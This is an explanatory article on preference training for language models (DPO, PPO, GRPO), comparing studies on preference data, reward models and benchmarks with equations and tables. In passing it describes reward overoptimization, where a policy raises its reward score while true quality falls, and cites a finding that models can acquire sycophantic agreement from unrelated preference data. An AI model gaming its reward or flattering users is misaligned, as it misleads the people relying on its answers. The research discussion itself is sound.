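# Better preference data or larger reward models: what improves RLHF, and what each gain costs on other benchmarks

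## How preference training works and which parts can be changed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022 and says it trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method. "Preference training" is now the more accurate term, because the annotator is often another language model and one of the most popular algorithms does no reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

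A team that wants to improve preference training can change the comparisons themselves (the preference data), the algorithm that learns from them, the reward model that turns them into a score, or the prompts the model practises on. Which change is most worth the effort is an empirical question, and it is hard to settle because a change that raises one benchmark often lowers another. In June 2024, Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington varied the four parts in turn and ranked them in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

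### From base model to preference training

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, most of it from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model's output with that of a version trained further. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and a note about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gives George W. Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

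Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that work by training the model to imitate example responses to prompts, token by token. This is still next-token prediction, but on better-chosen text. SFT data contain no examples of responses to avoid. Preference training adds them by pairing each chosen response with a rejected one, and its training signal applies to the response as a whole. It can't replace SFT, because a model that doesn't yet answer questions produces few responses worth comparing.

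The datasets have grown a lot since InstructGPT, which used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for its reward model and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a small run of reinforcement learning in which a program, not a reward model, checked the answers. The September 2026 revision of his book describes preference training as one stage among several. Some laboratories now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, then distil them into one. The 2024 study predates most of these changes and describes preference training as the last step before a model's release.

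How the four parts are used depends on the algorithm. With PPO (proximal policy optimization), the preference pairs train only the reward model. The policy, meaning the language model in training, answers a separate set of prompts, and the reward model scores its answers. Nobody has to write or rate responses to these policy prompts in advance. With DPO (direct preference optimization), the pairs train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or policy prompts, so a team can change only the data and the algorithm. "Better data" also means something slightly different for each algorithm, since a DPO policy learns from the text of the pairs and a PPO policy learns from what the reward model has generalised from them.

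### Turning comparisons into a score

To make a reward model, one usually takes the SFT model and swaps its output layer for a small one that returns a single number for a prompt and a complete response. Fitting that number to comparisons requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

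$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The score that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to a response $y$ is $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which comes to minimising this loss:

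$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response in a pair 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the annotator's choice. The loss on this pair is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

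Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A score of 1.2 is therefore good or bad only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. The loss also doesn't measure truth or correctness. A reward model learns whatever separates chosen from rejected responses in its data, so if the chosen ones tend to be longer, it can learn to reward length.

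### Rewarding responses, penalising drift

Given a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the policy to produce high-scoring responses. The standard objective does this with a restraint attached:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. $D_\pi$ is the set of policy prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and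 it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

Suppose a response scores 1.2 and its log-ratio is 10. The policy is then about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to write exactly this text, which over 200 tokens averages about 5% more per token. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 and the net score is 0.7. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the penalty rises to 2, which is more than the response scored.

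The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on the kind of response it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that, without the penalty, a policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. When the policy moves too far from the responses the reward model was trained on, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

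### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

Rafailov's group started from the fact that this objective has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, one takes the reference model, multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and divides by whatever number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ directly is hopeless, since it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

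$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of the annotator's choice written in terms of the policy alone, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

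The loss on a pair depends on $\beta$ and the log-ratio margin, which is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the margin to 5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the probability rises to $\sigma(0.1\times 5)\approx 0.62$ and the loss falls to 0.47. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the value Ivison and colleagues settled on, the same margin gives a probability of only 0.51 and a loss of 0.67. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

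A margin of 5 can arise in more than one way. The chosen response might have gained 2 in log-probability while the rejected one lost 3, or the chosen response might have lost 3 while the rejected one lost 8. The training loss is the same in both cases. Lambert reports that both probabilities commonly fall, with the rejected one falling faster. The probability they lose shifts to responses outside the pair.

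Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how badly the policy currently ranks the two. In the worked example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the method could make the model's text degenerate.

### PPO, step by step

PPO optimizes the objective by trial and error, using responses that the policy generates during training. One round works as follows, with some settings from the Ivison study.

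1. Sample. The policy answers a batch of 64 prompts, one response each, with at most 1,024 tokens per response.
2. Score. The reward model gives each finished response a single number. A response that hits the length limit before it ends gets a large negative score instead, such as −10.
3. Penalise drift. Every token costs $\beta$ times the log-ratio between policy and reference model at that token. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token.
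4. Estimate the advantage. A further network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that did come minus this prediction. If the value model predicted 0.5 halfway through a response and the remainder brought 0.7, the advantage at that point is 0.2: the response turned out better than usual.
5. Update. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also corrects the value model's predictions.

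The update in step 5 has a limit of its own. For token $y_t$ with advantage $A_t$, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that token, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it wrote the response, and clip cuts $\rho_t$ off at the two bounds. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, once a good token has become 20% more likely than it was at the time of writing, making it likelier still gains nothing. It's easy to confuse this with the KL penalty. The clipping restrains a single update relative to the policy of a moment ago, whereas the KL penalty restrains the whole run relative to its starting point. (In their appendix Ivison and colleagues print the reference model in the denominator, which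 would blur the two. The standard form, which Lambert gives, has the old policy.)

PPO keeps four models running (policy, reference, reward and value), while DPO needs only the policy and the reference. In the Ivison group's PPO runs, generating responses took more than 95% of the training time. The advantage of PPO is that it trains on on-policy data, so the policy gets feedback on its own current responses, including its mistakes. DPO in its usual form learns from a fixed set of responses that other models may have written long before.

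### GRPO and best-of-N

DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in its work on mathematical models. GRPO drops the value model. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 1.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.32, so the advantages are roughly 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, though many people who use GRPO for reasoning tasks switch the penalty off. When the scores in a group barely differ, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns small differences into large advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason. The scores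 can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer. The 2024 comparison included neither GRPO nor any other algorithm that trains on the policy's own fresh responses without a value model, so its conclusions about the choice of algorithm cover only DPO and PPO.

In best-of-N, the model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy is not trained, but each answer takes N times as much computation. The method is useful for testing reward models because everything else can be held constant. Ivison and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from their SFT model and gave the same 16 to each reward model, so any difference in the result came from the scoring. They left out multiple-choice questions, where picking the best response would just mean picking the right option. Rejection sampling, a related method,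 adds another round of SFT on the highest-scoring responses.

### How the 2024 study compared the parts

Every policy in the main experiments started from Tülu 2 13B, which the Allen Institute had made from Llama 2 13B by SFT. The reward models were also built from the Tülu 2 series. Ivison and colleagues then changed one part at a time and mostly kept the best option for the next comparison.

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" tested each part of preference training separately. It first compared 14 preference datasets from human annotators, websites and language models by running DPO on each. It then compared DPO with PPO on five of those datasets, using the same pairs for both and cutting the larger sets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models scored by GPT-4. To test the reward model, it ran PPO with four versions, which had 13 billion or 70 billion parameters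 and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of about 260,000 pairs. It also replaced the prompts used to train the policy with sets containing more mathematics, or more of both mathematics and code. Finally, it repeated the main recipe on Llama 3 8B.

The experiments did not strictly change one component at a time. Runs with a 70B reward model also used a lower $\beta$, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, because it had worked better in pilot runs. The comparison of all 14 datasets used only DPO, so it would have missed a dataset that produces a mediocre DPO policy but an excellent reward model, unless that dataset was among the five also tested with PPO.

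Every resulting policy went through 11 benchmarks in six categories.

| Category | Benchmark | What it measures | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | MMLU | Knowledge, in multiple-choice questions | Exact answer |
| Reasoning | GSM8k | Grade-school maths word problems | Exact answer: the last number in the response |
| Reasoning | Big Bench Hard | A collection of difficult reasoning tasks | Exact answer: the first word after a set phrase |
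| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Whether answers repeat popular falsehoods | Two classifiers, one for truth and one for informativeness |
| Coding | HumanEval+ | Writing short programs | Program check: test cases |
| Coding | MBPP+ | Writing short programs from a description | Program check: test cases |
| Safety | ToxiGen | Toxic text about social groups, after hateful prompts | Classifier for toxic language |
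| Safety | XSTest | Refusing 200 unsafe prompts while answering 250 safe ones | GPT-4, which spots refusals |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1 | General quality of responses to user requests | LLM judge: preference over a fixed rival response |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 2 | The same, with a correction for length | LLM judge |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Obeying checkable demands, such as a minimum word count | Program check |

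The coding figures are pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes the tests, so they measure what a model can do in its best attempt rather than how reliably it does it. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two responses is better. That judge is GPT-4, which also supplied the scores in UltraFeedback, so a policy trained on UltraFeedback learns the preferences of the model that later judges it. The only other row with this overlap is XSTest, and only on a loose reading.

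The study's overall figure averages the six category averages rather than the 11 benchmark scores, so the benchmarks have very unequal weights. MMLU and TruthfulQA are alone in their categories and count for a sixth each. GSM8k shares its category with one other benchmark and counts for a twelfth, and AlpacaEval 2 counts for an eighteenth. A 6-point gain on TruthfulQA therefore raises the overall average by one point, while the same gain on GSM8k raises it by half a point and on AlpacaEval 2 by a third of a point. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics or chat could draw a different order of importance from the same runs.

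Ivison and colleagues concluded that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the choice of algorithm, the quality of the reward model, and finally the choice of policy prompts. This ranking, which is the claim to be tested, is based on the differences they found among the options they tried: 14 datasets, but only two algorithms and four reward models. Trying more options tends to widen the gap between the best and worst, so some of the advantage they found for data may come from the number of datasets they tried.

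## Changing the preference data

In the study by Ivison and colleagues, the SFT model averages 56.8 over the six benchmark categories. Training it with DPO on each of the 14 datasets separately produces models that average between 51.5 and 61.0, with three of them scoring below the SFT model.

| Dataset | Type | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
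| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
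| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k (mathematics) | Human | 6,949 | 54.7 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
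| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The human datasets record the choices of annotators or volunteers, the web datasets contain pairs derived from votes on public posts, and the synthetic datasets come from language models. UltraFeedback appears twice because each response has two scores, an overall rating and an average of separate ratings for aspects such as helpfulness.

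With per-aspect scores, UltraFeedback raises the average by 4.2 points. Truthfulness rises by 12.7 points, which accounts for half of that improvement, and instruction following by 8.6, which accounts for another third. Reasoning rises by 3.1 and coding by 0.8, while safety and factuality change by no more than 0.1. Factuality hardly changes with any dataset. All 14 models score between 54.7 and 55.7, compared with 55.4 for the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues infer that preference training on public datasets mostly improves chat and style and is poor at teaching new facts. It also lowered coding scores in seven of the 14 models, by as much as 7.4 points, and the two Chatbot Arena datasets come last because of a large drop in safety.

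### Size, labels and prompts

Dataset size explains little of the table. HH-RLHF has 17 times as many pairs as HelpSteer and scores 0.1 higher, but these datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators. The study's comparison of algorithms isolates the effect of size better, because the team repeated DPO on three large datasets cut to UltraFeedback's size. StackExchange fell from 57.8 to 56.7, Nectar from 59.2 to 58.4 and HH-RLHF from 58.1 to 57.8, so size helps somewhat. StackExchange lost mainly truthfulness, which dropped from 67.4 to 56.2, while coding and instruction following improved. At equal size, UltraFeedback still leads StackExchange by 4.3 points, about four times the drop from removing 439,000 StackExchange pairs.

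In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They compared five public preference datasets on SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, keeping all training settings fixed. TuluDPO, the preference data from Tülu 3, performed best. They then built a mixture from all five datasets, keeping pairs with good prompts and a clear difference in quality between the responses. This mixture was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on key benchmarks.

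The effect of the labelling method is harder to judge. In the 2024 runs, per-aspect scores beat overall scores on UltraFeedback by 61.0 to 60.3, with the same prompts and the same pool of responses. HelpSteer, the other dataset with per-aspect scores, does well for its size. But the 0.7-point gap on UltraFeedback could be partly noise, since the same PPO set-up is listed at 62.2 in one of the study's tables and 61.7 in another. It is also unclear from the results whether people or models make better annotators. AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 labels beat its human labels by 0.7 points, but the GPT-4 set has twice as many pairs.

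The labels contain a lot of disagreement, no matter who makes them. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with a separate reward model, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs in four of their five datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Some of those disagreements are presumably the reward model's mistakes, and others involve responses of nearly equal quality.

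For prompt diversity, Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by where its prompts came from and trained on each part separately:

| Prompts from | Pairs | Overall average | Category in which this subset is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 20,939 | 58.9 | Truthfulness (62.4) |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 58.6 | Reasoning (50.6), coding (47.5, tied) |
| Evol Instruct | 10,000 | 58.1 | Factuality (55.5), coding (47.5, tied) |
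| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 57.9 | Instruction following (50.3) |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 57.8 | Safety (92.2) |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 56.7 | None |

No subset scores close to the full dataset's 61.0. The study takes this as a sign that diverse prompts matter, reporting that each source is best in some category, though its figures show no such category for TruthfulQA. The explanation is plausible, but every subset is also much smaller than the full dataset, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of size. A proper test would compare 10,000 pairs from one source with 10,000 drawn from all of them.

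The 811 prompts in the last row come from the benchmark that measures truthfulness, and training on them lowered the truthfulness score slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7. The main UltraFeedback runs left these prompts out. Leaked test questions therefore don't explain the 12.7-point gain.

### How good must the responses be?

Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses. One subset used only the highest-scoring models, such as GPT-4, another the middle group, and a third the weakest, such as Alpaca 7B and Falcon 40B. Each subset had 10,000 prompts, and each prompt came with the group's best response as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring response as the rejected one. Training on the strong subset gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle subset and 57.5 for the weak one, so the stronger models' responses were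 apparently no better to learn from. They concluded that which response is preferred matters more than the quality of the responses.

A year later, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt they collected five responses and ranked them with a large reward model. In one set of experiments they kept the worst response as rejected and varied the chosen one, and in the other they kept the best response as chosen and varied the rejected one. The results below are for UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs.

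| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8k | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 79.0 | 76.0 |

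Improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while making the rejected response worse, from "high" to "worst", added 2.9. Another experiment matched the chosen responses exactly and changed only the gap between chosen and rejected. Widening that gap added just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Pan and colleagues back this up with a derivation. Suppose that the chosen responses to a prompt follow a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones, drawn independently, a distribution $\pi_r$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

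$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

DPO favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimal policy is $\pi_c$, the distribution of chosen responses. Pan's group therefore argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

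That limit depends on the special case, though. In practice $\beta$ is usually 0.1 or lower, and the exponent then magnifies small differences. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one with bold headings and one without. The headings appear in 60% of chosen responses, 40% of rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's own. The formula then gives a policy that uses headings 69% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 99.97% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1. In both cases the policy goes further than the chosen responses in whatever direction separates them from the rejected ones. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

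### Learning from the difference between two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tests how SFT and DPO change the number of bold sections Llama 3.2 3B Instruct writes, which averages 5.9 per response before this training. SFT on responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three-section responses as chosen and two-section responses as rejected raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When both responses had three sections, the average barely changed.

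Geng and colleagues hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair (the delta) even if it already writes better responses than the chosen one. To test this on something more useful than headings, they took Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan's group also used, and kept the Tülu 3 prompts. In the original Tülu 3 data, models as large as 72B wrote the responses and GPT-4o picked the best. Geng and colleagues instead had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one, with no judge.

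| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | GSM8k | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 80.4 |

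Training on the cheaper preference pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the 1.5B Qwen model's responses over those of an even weaker model still brought a gain of 2.1 points, even though the Qwen model averages 11.4 points below Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

Pan's group and Geng's group started from the same model but disagree about whether the chosen response has to be good. Much of the disagreement is resolved by measuring the response's quality relative to the model being trained. Geng's group built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. Better chosen responses helped up to roughly the level of the model being trained, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but further improvement made little difference. Pan's tiers are relative to one another, and many of the responses come from the older models in UltraFeedback, so the lower tiers were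 probably below that level, where both groups would expect the quality of the chosen response to matter.

The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining difference. In Pan's table, the large effect is on AlpacaEval 2, while scores on GSM8k and IFEval change by about a point. Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, so a gain of 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 alone would raise their average by only about one point.

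The two groups also disagree about the gap. In Geng's experiments, widening the gap helped a lot, but only up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Even Pan's narrow gaps may have been past that point, but we can't convert Pan's reward-model scores into Geng's GPT-4o ratings to check.

Geng's runs also suggest why GPT-4's responses did so little for Tülu 2. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from the 72B Qwen model paired with responses from the 32B or 14B one made it worse than no preference training. The probability of both responses fell during these runs, so the model was probably unlearning text that was better than its own. The strong subset of UltraFeedback may have had the same problem, since its rejected responses also came from strong models. This is a guess, because the 2024 study didn't control the quality gap between paired responses within its subsets. Without that control,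 the subsets can't show that response quality is unimportant, since training on high-quality pairs with too small a gap could produce the same score as training on low-quality pairs with a large one.

The Allen Institute used the idea in its next family of models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team first tried to update its older preference data by having better models write the responses, but this brought no improvement. GPT-judged pairs built to keep a large difference between the chosen and rejected responses did much better than the old data. Pairs labelled by model size alone improved different benchmarks, and a mixture of both kinds worked best. The ideal number of pairs varied from task to task.

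### Where delta learning fails

The newest evidence is less favourable. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which consists of responses from many models judged by an LLM. They kept the prompts and regenerated the responses with one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points over the SFT model, while training on the regenerated data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs of models. They also trained six other models, of 1.5B to 8B parameters, on responses from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B. Three got worse, and the other three stayed level or gained far less than from the original data.

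Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models gives away the answer. If the larger model writes every chosen response, any habit of that model predicts the label, however irrelevant to quality. Suppose a habit appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who looks only at this habit can then guess the label with accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

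If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by learning to favor bullet points instead of quality. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs follow the same pattern. With many models, a model that often uses bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. Adding more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models tested.

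Unwanted traits might transfer the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from preference data unrelated to that tendency. Its tests include delta-learning pairs.

Curci and colleagues' results don't disprove Geng's. Geng's group had also trained OLMo 2 7B on Qwen 2.5 pairs. That model averaged 55.0, against 54.8 with the original OLMo 2 data, and its gains included 7 points on GSM8k. The two papers used different model pairs, students and benchmarks. Size alone can't explain the conflict, since Curci's students included 7B and 8B models. For now, delta learning seems to work for certain combinations of models, and a team would have to test it on its own combination.

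### The same pairs, different models

If the level of the model in training matters this much, a preference pair can't have the same value for every model. In the five-dataset comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, training on UltraFeedback raised the Qwen model's IFEval score by 7.7 points and lowered the Llama model's by 0.9, although both models were trained with the same SFT data and DPO settings.

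Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tried to measure the value of individual preference pairs. They started from influence functions, which estimate how a training example changes the loss on held-out data. In simplified form, a pair's influence is the dot product of the gradient of its own loss and the gradient of the average loss on the held-out pairs. A large positive influence means that training on the pair should also reduce the loss on the held-out pairs. Both gradients depend on the model's current parameters, so a pair's influence varies between models and changes during training.

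In tests on two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, the middle third of pairs by influence worked best as training data. The pairs with the highest influence led to overfitting, and those with the lowest did harm. Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on Llama 3.2 1B, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two quantities that took five minutes to compute. One compares the model's loss on a pair with the loss of a second model trained on the held-out data. The other is the margin by which the model already favours the chosen response.

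On Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 64% of UltraFeedback in this way raised the AlpacaEval win rate against the SFT model from 78.4% to 87.1%. Training on only the discarded pairs gave 61.2%. Selecting the same share by GPT-4's scores, without regard to the model being trained, was less reliable. On Vicuna-Bench, a small set of chat questions, it raised the win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 62.1% to 52.2% for Qwen3 8B. All of these win rates come from LLM judges, and the judge's separate absolute scores for Qwen3 8B rose slightly even though its win rate fell. The evidence that a pair's value depends on the model being trained is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is less certain.

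### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

Much of this evidence may be flawed because GPT-4 both labelled UltraFeedback and judges AlpacaEval. A model trained on UltraFeedback might score higher on AlpacaEval without becoming more useful to people. Ivison and colleagues raise this possibility themselves when they find that AlpacaEval 2 scores keep rising under a weaker KL penalty while other scores fall.

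The objection is strongest for instruction following, where GPT-4 judges two of the three benchmarks. The study doesn't report these benchmarks separately for its DPO runs, but it does for best-of-16 sampling. There, a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval 1 from 78.9 to 91.6 and AlpacaEval 2 from 5.0 to 20.5. IFEval, which a program checks, rose only from 43.4 to 47.1. If the DPO runs followed a similar pattern, most of their 8.6-point gain in instruction following came from the two benchmarks that GPT-4 judges.

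With the whole category dropped, the SFT model averages 59.3 over the other five, and UltraFeedback with per-aspect scores averages 62.7, still the highest of the 14. Its lead over Nectar, the best of the other datasets, shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.1. Separate classifiers judge truthfulness, so the large gain there can't come from matching GPT-4's preferences. If truthfulness is dropped too, UltraFeedback beats the SFT model by only 1.0 point, and PRM800k, which has fewer than 7,000 pairs about mathematics, beats it by 0.9.

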